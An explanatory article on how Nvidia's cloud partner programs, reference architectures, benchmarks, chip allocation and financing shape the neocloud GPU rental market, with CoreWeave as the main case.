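# Nvidia's cloud partner programs and DGX Cloud Lepton: does a chipmaker control the GPU rental market?

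## What are neoclouds, and how is GPU capacity rented?

A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, the chips used to train and run most AI models. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are among the best known. Neoclouds compete with hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hyperscalers also rent out GPUs, but they sell storage, databases and ordinary computing as well. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and "GPU" here means an Nvidia data-center GPU unless stated otherwise.

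Sources differ on which companies count as neoclouds. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* includes Vultr among its case studies but notes that Vultr is technically not a neocloud because it also has a traditional cloud business. TechInsights' *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, which relays figures from Synergy Research Group, counts OpenAI, so its revenue total includes subscriptions to AI models. A figure for "neocloud revenue" therefore means little without a list of the companies it covers. The term "Nvidia Cloud Partner" is also used loosely. Strictly, it refers to a company that Nvidia has admitted to its certification program, which not every neocloud has joined, but the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood has heard people use it as a synonym for neocloud.

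### From Nvidia to the developer

Several companies handle a GPU, or hold a claim on it, before a developer can use it. Nvidia often sells the chip first to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating who owns the world's AI chips. The server maker owns the GPU while building it into a machine with other GPUs, processors and network cards, then sells the machine to the neocloud. The neocloud's purchase contract may therefore be with the server maker, even though Nvidia decides how many chips reach each buyer when supply is short.

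Few neoclouds can pay for the machines with their own cash. CoreWeave, the largest, borrows much of the money through subsidiaries set up for that purpose. In August 2026 CoreWeave (2026) announced a $2.6 billion loan to one of them, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC. DDTL stands for "delayed draw term loan", which the borrower draws in stages as it buys equipment. The subsidiary in such a deal normally owns the GPUs, and the lenders have a claim on them and on the rent that customers have promised to pay. Some of these loans are non-recourse, which means that after a default the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but not the parent company's. An $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave reported for the first quarter of 2026 was non-recourse.

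The servers also need a building with a large supply of electricity, which many neoclouds lease. Under a colocation lease, the landlord provides the space, power and cooling, and the neocloud brings and operates its own servers. Companies sign for power long before they can use it. In mid-2026, CoreWeave had about 3.7 gigawatts under contract and 1.5 gigawatts in operation, according to The Energy Mag. A landlord with one heavily indebted tenant could lose its rent if that tenant defaults, and Nvidia has guaranteed some neoclouds' leases.

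The developer, at the end of the chain, signs a service contract with the neocloud and uses the GPU over the network, but owns none of the hardware. According to *5 Ways Neocloud Will Disrupt the Original Cloud Disruptors*, by the research firm TBR, hyperscalers are among the largest customers of neoclouds. A developer may therefore have a contract with a hyperscaler for a GPU that a neocloud operates, a lender finances, and a landlord houses.

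A neocloud's contracts with customers, suppliers and lenders depend on each other. According to Contrary Research, many customers will not commit until they see chips in a facility, the neocloud cannot buy chips or sign a lease without financing, and lenders want to see signed customers first. Only a few newcomers win a creditworthy customer with their first project. Hyperscalers avoid the problem because they can pay for much of their construction themselves. For other companies, a rich third party's promise to invest, rent capacity or guarantee a lease can decide whether a project starts.

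### Ways of renting

Rental prices are per GPU-hour, meaning one GPU for one hour. In the simplest form of rental, on demand, the customer starts a machine, pays by the hour and stops when finished. Spot capacity is cheaper, but the provider may take the machine back when someone else will pay more. A reservation secures a set number of GPUs for days, months or a year. Amazon sells short reservations as prepaid "Capacity Blocks", at $5.97 per GPU-hour for the H100, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Traders still use the H100, a 2022 chip, as the benchmark for prices. Converge Digest reported that CoreWeave added spot capacity and a more flexible type of reservation in early 2026.

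Most of the money is in longer commitments. AI laboratories and large technology companies rent whole clusters, thousands of GPUs wired together, for several years on "take-or-pay" terms, which means they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average length of its committed contracts at about five years. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue by the end of September 2026.

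Because the products differ so much, the same chip rents at many prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) reports that on-demand offers range from about $2 to $12, with the hyperscalers' eight-GPU machines at the top. Narahari writes for Akash, which itself rents out H100s at $2.73.

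Akash is a peer marketplace, where people and companies list their machines for customers to rent, much as owners list apartments on a holiday-rental site. Vast.ai is another, and IntuitionLabs found its lowest H100 price there, at $1.49. Sellers range from small data centers to companies with a few spare servers, so prices are low, but buyers have to judge each seller's reliability and security. Brokers handle larger deals. They look for a block of capacity for a customer who needs a cluster, or for a new tenant for a company that reserved more than it can use, and they earn a commission or the difference between the two prices. Other services use software to send a customer's work to whichever cloud has room. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists such "rental routers/aggregators" as a source of prices, alongside hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces. Marketplaces,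 brokers and routers are all aggregation layers, which bring together capacity from many sellers and offer it to many buyers. With DGX Cloud Lepton, announced in 2025, Nvidia tried to create an aggregation layer of its own.

### Why the chips have to stay busy

A GPU costs its owner nearly as much when idle as when rented. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of GB200s, a recent Nvidia system, typically costs under $50,000 per GPU, including networking. It also estimates CoreWeave's revenue by assuming that chips of this generation rent for $3 an hour each, and the result is close to what the company reported for 2025.

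Suppose, then, that a neocloud borrows $50,000 for one GPU and repays it in equal installments over five years. At 7.5 percent interest, the top of the range that Dina gives for CoreWeave's next contract-backed loan, the installments come to about $12,000 a year. The building, the electricity and the staff cost extra. Take $1 an hour for these, a round number for illustration, and assume that it falls due whether or not anyone rents the chip. That adds $8,760 a year. The number of hours the neocloud must sell is then

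($12,000 + $8,760) ÷ $3 = 6,920 hours,

or 79 percent of the year. If it sells only 60 percent, it ends the year about $5,000 short on each GPU, which makes $50 million on a cluster of 10,000.

The break-even point is sensitive to price. At $2.50 an hour, the neocloud has to rent the chip out 95 percent of the time to break even, and below about $2.37 it loses money even if the chip is always rented. Interest matters somewhat less. Some CoreWeave bonds have recently yielded more than 16 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). At that rate, the break-even point for a chip rented at $3 an hour rises from 79 to 89 percent.

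In late 2026, prices favor GPU owners. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised rate for the newest generation at $5.45 in November, up from $2.12 in October 2024. At that rate, the GPU in the example would pay for itself if customers rented it 44 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because Sarı's newest-generation group also includes AMD chips and a gaming card, and its makeup changes from month to month. Advertised rates also apply only to capacity that a neocloud has not already promised at an older price.

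Lenders prefer to avoid this uncertainty, so take-or-pay contracts matter a lot to them. Such a contract fixes the price and moves the risk of an idle chip to the customer, but only for as long as it lasts. CoreWeave's August loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. In the example above, the neocloud would still owe about $22,000 per GPU after three years and would have to find a new customer at the market price at that time. Past prices are an uncertain guide to what that would be. In Sarı's data, prices for the group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over two years, while those for even older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The August loan costs 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate, whereas the floating part of the $8.5 billion loan cost 2.25 points above it. The renewal risk probably explains some of that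 gap.

Neoclouds also have less financial room for error than their larger rivals. TBR estimates that they charge 30 to 60 percent less than the major hyperscalers for the same services. They also pay more for hardware. Epoch AI cites a finding by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, that hyperscalers get servers 5 to 10 percent cheaper. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue grew 168 percent to $3.66 billion, Dina reports, but its operating income of $207 million did not cover its interest costs of $846 million, and its debt stood at about $46.9 billion. Part of this shortfall comes from growth, because a company pays interest on new machines before they earn anything. Even so, CoreWeave has ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company at current rates. Wheatley reports that its chief executive told analysts most of its capital for 2027 would come from customers'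 prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia.

### How fragmented is the market?

Many companies rent out GPUs. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU clouds, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) count 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition and 124 in the firm's first survey. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, and the list includes a few hyperscalers. They reviewed 77 of the 323 and judged only 19 good enough for a medal. Only CoreWeave and Nebius reached the top tier.

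Capacity is much less evenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with the computing power of about 852,000 H100s. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. Outsiders know little about the hundreds of smaller companies. Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate told TechTarget in 2025 that the leading GPU clouds could afford to move to each new generation of chips but the emerging ones could not, and that some of the emerging ones were struggling to find any customers. The GPU shortage has since made customers easier to find. Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero".

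Even CoreWeave is small compared with the hyperscalers. You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. CoreWeave's fleet at the turn of the year would be about 4 percent of that. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The five own around 60 percent of the computing power from Nvidia chips alone. Roughly a quarter belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually, and it thinks neoclouds may hold most of that. If so, neoclouds including CoreWeave would have between a sixth and three tenths of all Nvidia computing power.

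These are shares of ownership, and the rental market is divided differently. Hyperscalers keep a substantial part of their GPUs for their own products (Meta keeps nearly all of its GPUs), and they rent additional GPUs from neoclouds. Neoclouds may therefore matter more to a developer looking for a cluster than their share of the world's chips suggests.

Nvidia deals with these companies in four roles. It supplies them with GPUs, certifies some of them by admitting them to its partner program and testing their performance, and finances some through investments such as its $2 billion purchase of CoreWeave shares in early 2026. With Lepton, it also became a platform operator. These roles raise two questions. The first, about concentration, is whether the four roles together bring a market of several hundred sellers back under one company's influence. The second, about enforceability, is whether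 they let Nvidia, or a government acting through Nvidia, see how customers use rented GPUs and stop uses that break the rules. The questions need separate answers because a supplier can have great power over its buyers' businesses and still be unable to tell what runs on the machines it sold them.

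## What does it take to become an Nvidia Cloud Partner?

Nvidia's cloud program is one branch of the Nvidia Partner Network, which also includes distributors, server makers, storage suppliers and data-center builders. According to Nvidia's overview of the network, the cloud branch is for companies whose main business is offering hosted software and services to end customers on Nvidia products. That description covers a neocloud but not a bank that runs GPUs only for its own staff.

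### Admission

Nvidia sorts partners into three levels in many branches of its partner program. Registered partners invest in Nvidia's sales and technical training and get access to product, sales and marketing tools. Preferred partners work toward training, revenue and other goals, and receive further benefits. Elite is the highest level. Vultr announced in 2023 that it had reached Elite status as a cloud service provider. Some branches have only one level, however, and Nvidia does not say publicly which arrangement now applies to cloud partners.

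Nvidia publishes even less about how it chooses its cloud partners. It gives no minimum number of GPUs, revenue threshold, fee or timetable for a decision. It also doesn't list grounds for rejecting an applicant or removing a member. Its brochure for the network says only that benefits and requirements vary by type of partner, level and area of expertise. Applicants presumably learn the terms from Nvidia while applying, but outsiders cannot check whether it holds them all to the same standard.

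It is also unclear what membership certifies. Groq, which designed its own AI chips before most of its staff moved to Nvidia in a $20 billion deal, joined the program in August 2026. According to *Круг замкнулся* (2026), a report by the Russian trade outlet ServerNews, the status certifies Groq to design, deploy and operate Nvidia-based systems worldwide to Nvidia's standards. That makes it sound as if every member builds to Nvidia's blueprint, the reference architecture.

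Nvidia probably doesn't require ordinary cloud partners to adhere strictly to its reference architecture, although it has not said so outright. In October 2024 it introduced a separate, invitation-only designation, Reference Platform NCP. The designation is for selected partners that run large clusters built in coordination with Nvidia and that adhere to a tested reference architecture, as Nvidia explains in its introduction to the architecture. If every partner had to follow the architecture strictly, Nvidia would have little reason to single out some partners for doing so.

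### The reference architecture and the software guide

The reference architecture is a design for a whole GPU data center. The servers come from Nvidia or from manufacturers that build around its GPUs, and the storage comes from suppliers that Nvidia has certified. The design has two networks. One carries "east-west" traffic between the GPU servers, which exchange data constantly while they train a model together. It uses either InfiniBand, a fast networking technology of which Nvidia is the main supplier, or Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet. The other carries "north-south" traffic between the servers and storage or the outside world. It runs through BlueField cards, Nvidia processors that take over networking and security tasks from the server's main processor. The design also includes management tools and Nvidia AI Enterprise, a paid software bundle for building and running AI models.

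Nvidia makes its design mandatory for some partners. Nvidia's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* applies to partners that build clusters for inference companies, which run finished AI models for users. The GB300 NVL72 is a recent Nvidia system with 72 GPUs in a rack. A partner building such a cluster must follow Nvidia's designs for the building, the cluster and the storage, and must use BlueField with either InfiniBand or Spectrum-X. The detailed designs are on a partner portal that requires approval from an Nvidia representative, and Nvidia warns that inference companies may not be able to see them. A customer may therefore be unable to check whether a cloud provider follows the designs.

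Nvidia leaves partners more freedom in software. The *NCP Software Reference Guide* divides a GPU cloud's software into three layers. The lowest supplies physical or virtual machines. The middle layer provides Kubernetes, an open-source system for spreading software across many machines, which the cloud company manages for the customer. The top layer offers ready-made services for training and running models. For each layer, the guide lists what a cloud should be able to do, such as keeping customers' work separate. Nvidia tells partners to use the guide as a checklist to find gaps in what they offer. Nvidia's own software is optional, so partners can fill those gaps with open-source tools or other suppliers' products.

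### What partners get

Much of the benefit is engineering help. Nvidia's specialists physically install and set up the cluster, and its experts are available to help with problems during or after deployment. This is probably most useful to a company that has never run thousands of GPUs as one machine.

Nvidia also helps its cloud partners find customers. It publishes a list of them and refers developers to it. According to Nvidia's page on the cloud program, members of Inception, its program for start-ups, and Connect, its program for software companies, can request free cloud credits from these partners. The credits give a young company a reason to start on a partner's cloud, and it may stay once it has to pay. Nvidia does not advertise earlier delivery of scarce chips as a benefit of membership.

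### Three labels that are easy to confuse

A neocloud's website may carry several Nvidia labels, and they describe different things.

| Label | What Nvidia assesses | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Cloud Partner | The company, on terms that are mostly not public | Companies whose main business is hosted services on Nvidia products |
| AI Cloud Ready | Software for running a GPU cloud | Suppliers of such software |
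| Exemplar Cloud | The speed of a cluster on set benchmarks | Any cloud provider, including hyperscalers |

To earn AI Cloud Ready validation, a software supplier puts its product through automated tests based on the software guide, and the results then go through a joint review. Nvidia does not prescribe particular technologies. Cloud companies can also run the same tests on their own systems. OpenNebula, an open-source platform for managing clouds, completed the validation process in September 2026. *Inside OpenNebula's NVIDIA AI Cloud Ready Validated Architecture* (Montero, 2026) presents the platform as an option for Nvidia Cloud Partners and for neoclouds generally. Installing OpenNebula gives a neocloud a validated product but does not make the company a partner, and its GPUs may still run slowly.

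The Exemplar Cloud test measures speed. Nvidia (2026) describes it in its *Requirements for AI Clouds*, a document written mainly for partners that rent capacity to Nvidia itself. The provider runs every workload in Nvidia's latest public benchmark set on a cluster that uses one type of hardware and has, for example, 512 GPUs. The results must come within 5 percent of a target Nvidia supplies. Vultr (2026) passed in April with a 512-GPU cluster that trained 11 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron.

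Inference has its own test, which CoreWeave was among the first to pass. The test's workloads differ in prompt and answer length, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The chat workload has 128 tokens in and 128 out, while the summarization workload has about 8,000 in and 512 out. A cloud could do well on one and badly on the other, because reading a long prompt and generating a long answer strain the hardware differently.

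Providers earn Exemplar Cloud status for particular hardware. CoreWeave was the first to earn it on the GB200, the generation before the GB300, and reports that it beat Nvidia's targets. Nebius has earned it on several generations from the H200 to the GB300, and Vultr on the B200. Chowdhury (2026), in *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, reports that the neocloud Nscale ran the full set of training benchmarks in June and gained the status in July. Among hyperscalers, Oracle's *OCI achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud NVIDIA GB200* reports that Oracle qualified on the GB200 after qualifying earlier on the B200, and Aznar (2026), in *Azure Recognized as an NVIDIA Cloud Exemplar*, announced Microsoft's status in February.

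These announcements come from the companies themselves, and Nvidia sets both the test's workloads and its target. A pass is still useful to a buyer because it shows that the provider got a large cluster of that type to run about as fast as Nvidia thinks it should. It is weaker evidence about the provider's other clusters.

### Why identical hardware runs at different speeds

In a July 2026 article for engineers, Nvidia reports that partners' clusters routinely train models 8 to 12 percent more slowly than its reference architecture, with the same hardware, model and amount of data per training step. Customers of these clusters effectively pay more for the same work, even though the hourly rate doesn't change. Renting 512 GPUs for 30 days at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $1.1 million, and if the cluster does 12 percent less work, about $130,000 of that is wasted.

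The causes are usually small settings whose effects add up. One H100 cluster trained a Llama model 12 percent more slowly than the reference. Its firmware prevented idle CPU cores from entering deep sleep, so they kept drawing power, and the busy cores that feed work to the GPUs ran at 3.0 gigahertz instead of 3.8. Some of the cloud's management software also competed with the training job for the same cores. After engineers fixed these and related settings, the gap shrank to 3 percent.

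Other faults are easy to miss in a quick check. On a GB200 cluster that used virtual machines, ordinary models trained within 3 percent of the reference speed, but each training step of DeepSeek-V3, which gives the GPUs many very small tasks, took 12 to 14 percent longer, so a test with only one model could have missed the problem. On a B200 cluster, training ran 13 to 53 percent below the reference, although network tests on the machines looked normal. A file describing how the GPUs were connected was on the machine but not inside the container, the isolated software environment where the job ran, so the communication software used a guessed layout and reported no error.

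Nvidia does not say how many clusters its figure of 8 to 12 percent is based on. It chose the cases to illustrate faults that engineers had found and fixed, so they do not show how common each fault is. The cases suggest why help from Nvidia's engineers is valuable to a new neocloud, and why a list of a cloud's chips is a poor guide to what a customer will get. Exemplar status reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it, because customers on many clouds prepare their own containers and can repeat the mistake made on the B200 cluster, even on a cloud that has passed every test.

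### Is membership voluntary?

A company can rent out Nvidia GPUs without joining the program, and some do. For a time, however, Nvidia's software terms allowed it to make some companies join. The March 2024 version of its AI Product Agreement had a clause for companies that offered Nvidia's AI products to others together with hardware, as a cloud or managed service. Under this clause, Nvidia "may require you to participate in an NVIDIA program", such as the partner network's cloud program.

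The agreement covered Nvidia AI Enterprise, a catalog of free AI software, tools for managing clusters, and vGPU, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. It also listed drivers and CUDA as examples of the proprietary software it governed. Most software for Nvidia GPUs depends on CUDA, a programming platform, so the clause could have applied to many clouds that didn't sell Nvidia's paid products. Whether it applied to a particular neocloud would have depended on what software the neocloud offered with its machines and how that software was licensed to it.

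Nvidia has since dropped the clause from its AI product terms. It was already missing from the May 2025 version and does not appear in the current one, dated April 15, 2026. The current terms cover Nvidia AI Enterprise, the free catalog and several tools for managing clusters. A company may now offer the software as a service, as part of its own product and on infrastructure it owns or leases, without joining a program. It must pay the applicable fees and, if Nvidia asks, report up to once a month which software it and its customers are using, in what quantity and between which dates.

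Even after the change, Nvidia's general software license refers to separate terms for vGPU, networking products and confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. A cloud company that offers any of these also has to check those terms.

Nvidia does not appear to have publicly enforced the old clause. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia never used the clause, since it could have raised the matter privately with a company that wanted chips or technical help. Commercial pressure probably matters more than the license. Microsoft can sell GPU capacity on its reputation, but a new neocloud has to persuade customers and lenders that it can run a cluster, and help from Nvidia's engineers and a place on its partner list make that easier.

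### Easier to leave a cloud, harder to leave Nvidia

Common designs can make it easier for customers to switch away from a neocloud, while also making the neocloud more dependent on Nvidia.

A customer can move between clouds more easily if both have the same GPUs, similar networks and managed Kubernetes, because most of its software will run on either. Nvidia encourages this in its GB300 requirements by barring partners from locking customers into proprietary versions of the Kubernetes components for networking, storage and scheduling. Nvidia also notes there that each partner gives customers access to clusters in its own way, which causes friction for inference companies, and it wants partners to adopt a common method.

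Small clouds gain from this because buyers can compare them with larger ones. But a neocloud whose service is nearly the same as its competitors' has to compete mostly on price, which is hard for a company with heavy debts.

Nanos and colleagues also rate these clouds, and they publish their ratings independently. They test many things that Exemplar status does not cover, such as customer support, monitoring and the user interface. But Nvidia's general license forbids users to publish benchmark results for the licensed software without written permission, apart from exceptions that Nvidia sets out in a separate document.

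A neocloud that follows the reference architecture buys both its GPUs and its network from Nvidia, and chooses its storage from suppliers that Nvidia has certified. Nvidia licenses CUDA and its drivers only for Nvidia systems, and its general license forbids users to replace its components with other software that implements the same programming interfaces. A neocloud that adds chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, therefore needs a second set of software and staff who know how to tune it.

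Most of this dependence would exist without the partner program. Customers ask for Nvidia GPUs because their software already uses CUDA, and the license restrictions apply to members and non-members alike. The program mainly adds pressure to use Nvidia's networking equipment. A partner building a GB300 cluster under the inference requirements must use that equipment, but the Exemplar test allows more choice because it measures speed. Nvidia says in its July article that engineers can run its pre-test diagnostics on clusters that use RoCE, a fast form of Ethernet that other companies' switches also support. A neocloud could in principle reach the 5 percent mark with another company's switches, although it would have to do more of the tuning itself.

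## How does Nvidia decide who gets scarce GPUs?

When customers order more GPUs than Nvidia can deliver, Nvidia decides who waits. It publishes no rules for this, so outsiders rely on remarks by its executives, accounts from people who deal with it, and the dates when cloud providers first offered each new chip. The fullest statement of the policy is in *Jensen Huang*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 interview with Nvidia's founder and chief executive.

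### The queue as Nvidia describes it

Nvidia starts by asking customers to forecast what they will need, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. Only a purchase order, not a forecast, holds a customer's place in line, and Huang said that Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out". The one exception he named is that Nvidia may serve another customer first, to keep its own output moving, if the buyer's data center is not ready or other components are missing.

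The exception makes commercial sense. Nvidia warns in its annual reports that customers can cancel, change or delay orders with little notice, so a finished building with electricity is stronger evidence that a buyer will take delivery than an order alone. Huang summarized the policy on an earnings call in February 2024, saying "We allocate fairly" and that Nvidia tries "to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Fortune, 2024). The second remark probably refers to chips that would sit unused until the buyer had somewhere to put them.

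Huang also told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and keeps to its quoted price, even if demand jumps. Prices for later orders can still change. Rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

Nvidia does not raise its prices enough to bring orders down to supply, so an early place in the queue is worth a lot of money. If rents rise by $1 per GPU-hour after a neocloud has bought 10,000 GPUs, the neocloud can collect up to $88 million more a year, and Nvidia gets none of it. If the same cluster arrives three months late, the neocloud loses about $65 million in rent at $3 per GPU-hour, and it may already be paying for the building.

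### Where Nvidia has a choice

This policy leaves Nvidia more room for judgment than "first in, first out" suggests. Huang did not say how Nvidia judges whether a site is ready, and said only that Nvidia "might" serve someone else first. When Nvidia passes over a buyer, it also has to choose which buyer to serve instead.

Nvidia can also affect which buyers are ready. Its lease guarantees and engineering help can allow a young neocloud to have a powered site months before a similar company without that support. Even if Nvidia then applied the readiness rule equally to both, the company it had helped would get its chips first.

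The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, from late November 2026, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has always kept a close eye on how the company divides chips among its cloud customers. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of that article, attributes the account to executives at hardware makers. It adds that Huang has to preserve clouds that are loyal to Nvidia rather than to AMD or Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Huang could watch deliveries closely and still run a fair queue, but favoring loyal customers would depart from the stated policy. The evidence that he does so is second-hand and comes from unnamed people.

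Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Huang resigned and that the board reinstated him a little over a week later, on November 23, 2026. His absence was too short for any change in deliveries to show, so it does not help to settle how much depends on him.

Server makers also influence waiting times. In Martin (2026), *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, a sales executive at a firm that builds Nvidia systems for customers says that Dell and MSI were quoting 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. Supermicro had stocked those models in advance at its own risk. A neocloud may therefore get its machines early because of the server maker it chose.

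### Has Nvidia favored CoreWeave?

By March 2023, CoreWeave was renting the H100 to the public, while Microsoft offered it only in a private preview and Amazon's H100 machines were not yet available. The research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped about 40,000 H100s to CoreWeave in 2023, compared with 50,000 each to Amazon and Google. CoreWeave had started out mining cryptocurrency and was tiny next to either of them. Nvidia also bought a stake in CoreWeave in spring 2023.

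These figures are probably the best public evidence of favoritism, but they have other possible explanations. CoreWeave had announced its H100 plans by November 2022, before the rush that followed ChatGPT, so it may have ordered early. It could also install Nvidia's systems more or less as designed, whereas Amazon and Google had to fit the chips into their own servers and networks. Amazon and Google also had their own AI chips, so they may have wanted fewer of Nvidia's. Only the dates and sizes of the orders could show which explanation is right, and neither Nvidia nor its customers publish them.

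CoreWeave has been early with every generation since, though "first" means something different in each announcement. Huang hand-delivered the first H200 server to OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and CoreWeave announced that August that it was the first cloud to offer the chip. Microsoft had a GB200 system running in October 2024, but CoreWeave was the first to make one generally available, in February 2025. CoreWeave installed the first GB300 system in July 2025, and Microsoft followed in October with a cluster of more than 4,600 GPUs for OpenAI.

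Vera Rubin, the newest generation, reached customers in autumn 2026. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, started up a Vera Rubin cluster at CoreWeave in early September. CoreWeave called Cognition's test the first inference benchmark that a customer had run on the new system. Other buyers must have received systems around the same time, because Shilov puts Nvidia's Vera Rubin revenue for the quarter at $20 billion, far more than one early cluster could account for.

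CoreWeave was early five times in a row, which is unlikely to be luck, but its speed could explain much of it. Its head of engineering told Patrizio that the company aims to bring new rack systems into production within days, and its customers can use the same tools on Vera Rubin as on the GB200 and GB300. Nvidia has good reason to send its first racks to a company that can get them working quickly and report any faults. Such a preference would be based on merit, but it would also reinforce itself, because CoreWeave learns from each early delivery how to handle the next one. A rival that gets the same racks six months later has less chance to show that it could have been just as fast.

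Microsoft designs its own AI chips but was still among the first to run Nvidia's GB200. This is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Nvidia supplies customers with competing chips last.

### Do buyers fear delays if they choose rival chips?

Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that many potential customers would deny having met Groq if Nvidia heard about it, because they worried that their Nvidia orders would then take longer to arrive. Ross was selling a competing product, so he had an interest in explaining why customers hesitated. He has since joined Nvidia.

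Large customers openly buy from Nvidia's rivals. OpenAI has deals with AMD and is developing its own chip. When Patel pointed this out to Huang, he replied that he was "not offended by other people using something else". Smaller clouds have begun to look at other suppliers too. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other smaller rivals were starting to win customers from Nvidia even before Huang resigned.

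OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to what a small neocloud can expect, however, because Nvidia would lose far more by annoying OpenAI than by delaying an order for 2,000 GPUs. In a shortage, the small buyer also couldn't tell whether a delay was a punishment, so it might avoid AMD to be safe, even if Nvidia has never punished anyone. Antitrust investigators could look for retaliation in delivery records and internal messages, but the public evidence shows only that rivals have described the fear.

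### The negotiations over DGX Cloud

Nvidia's talks with the large cloud companies over DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, are an early example of how scarcity can help it negotiate about other things. In 2022, Nvidia asked these companies to lease it servers in their data centers containing Nvidia chips, so that it could rent them to AI developers, some of whom were among the clouds' biggest customers. The clouds would earn rent from Nvidia but risked losing their direct relationship with the developers.

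Nvidia's position grew stronger as the talks went on, according to a 2023 report by The Information. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers wanted more Nvidia servers than the clouds could supply, and Nvidia was about to release the H100, which the clouds needed. Microsoft, Google and Oracle agreed to the proposal. Amazon did not at first, according to a person with direct knowledge of the decision, but in November 2023 Amazon and Nvidia announced that DGX Cloud would run on Amazon's cloud as well.

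Amazon did not obviously suffer for refusing to host Nvidia's DGX Cloud, which weakens the case that Nvidia traded H100s for hosting. Amazon opened its H100 machines to all customers in July 2023, some weeks before Microsoft and Google did. Omdia estimates that Amazon received as many H100s that year as Google, which had agreed to host the service, and that Microsoft, which had also agreed, received three times as many as either. But Microsoft was also supplying OpenAI. Nvidia may not have needed to threaten anyone, because a cloud company that badly needs the next chip has reason to avoid a quarrel with the only company that sells it.

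Using servers in other companies' data centers limited what Nvidia could do with them, The Information later reported, and Nvidia talked to at least one data-center owner about leasing space of its own.

### Why Nvidia wants neoclouds to succeed

Hyperscalers are Nvidia's biggest customers, but several of them also design chips to replace its products. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. According to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other customers. Revenue from hyperscalers grew 71 percent in a year, while revenue from the other customers nearly tripled.

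Tunguz describes the second group as neoclouds and AI laboratories that build no competing chips. This is slightly oversimplified, since Nvidia's category also includes industrial companies and other businesses, and OpenAI is working on a chip. But the description fits most neoclouds, which could hardly afford to design one. If neoclouds disappeared, Nvidia would depend more on a few very large buyers, each of which could demand a lower price or move more of its work to its own chips.

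Industry observers give similar accounts of why Nvidia supports neoclouds. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* presents Huang as bankrolling them "to engineer a multipolar world". The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand its market beyond the tech giants. In The Information's sponsored write-up of a panel, Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, said that Nvidia is happy to sell to Meta and Google but also wants to do business with "the next Anthropic and OpenAI". Lambda benefits if lenders believe this, but the reasoning is plausible.

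Nvidia may also have needed buyers for a large increase in supply. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's prices had become too high even for major clouds, just as an "avalanche" of chip wafers and memory was about to arrive. Huang responded by making more deals to finance smaller clouds and data-center developers. According to Tunguz, Nvidia's purchase commitments had reached $390 billion by November, so it needs customers that can grow quickly.

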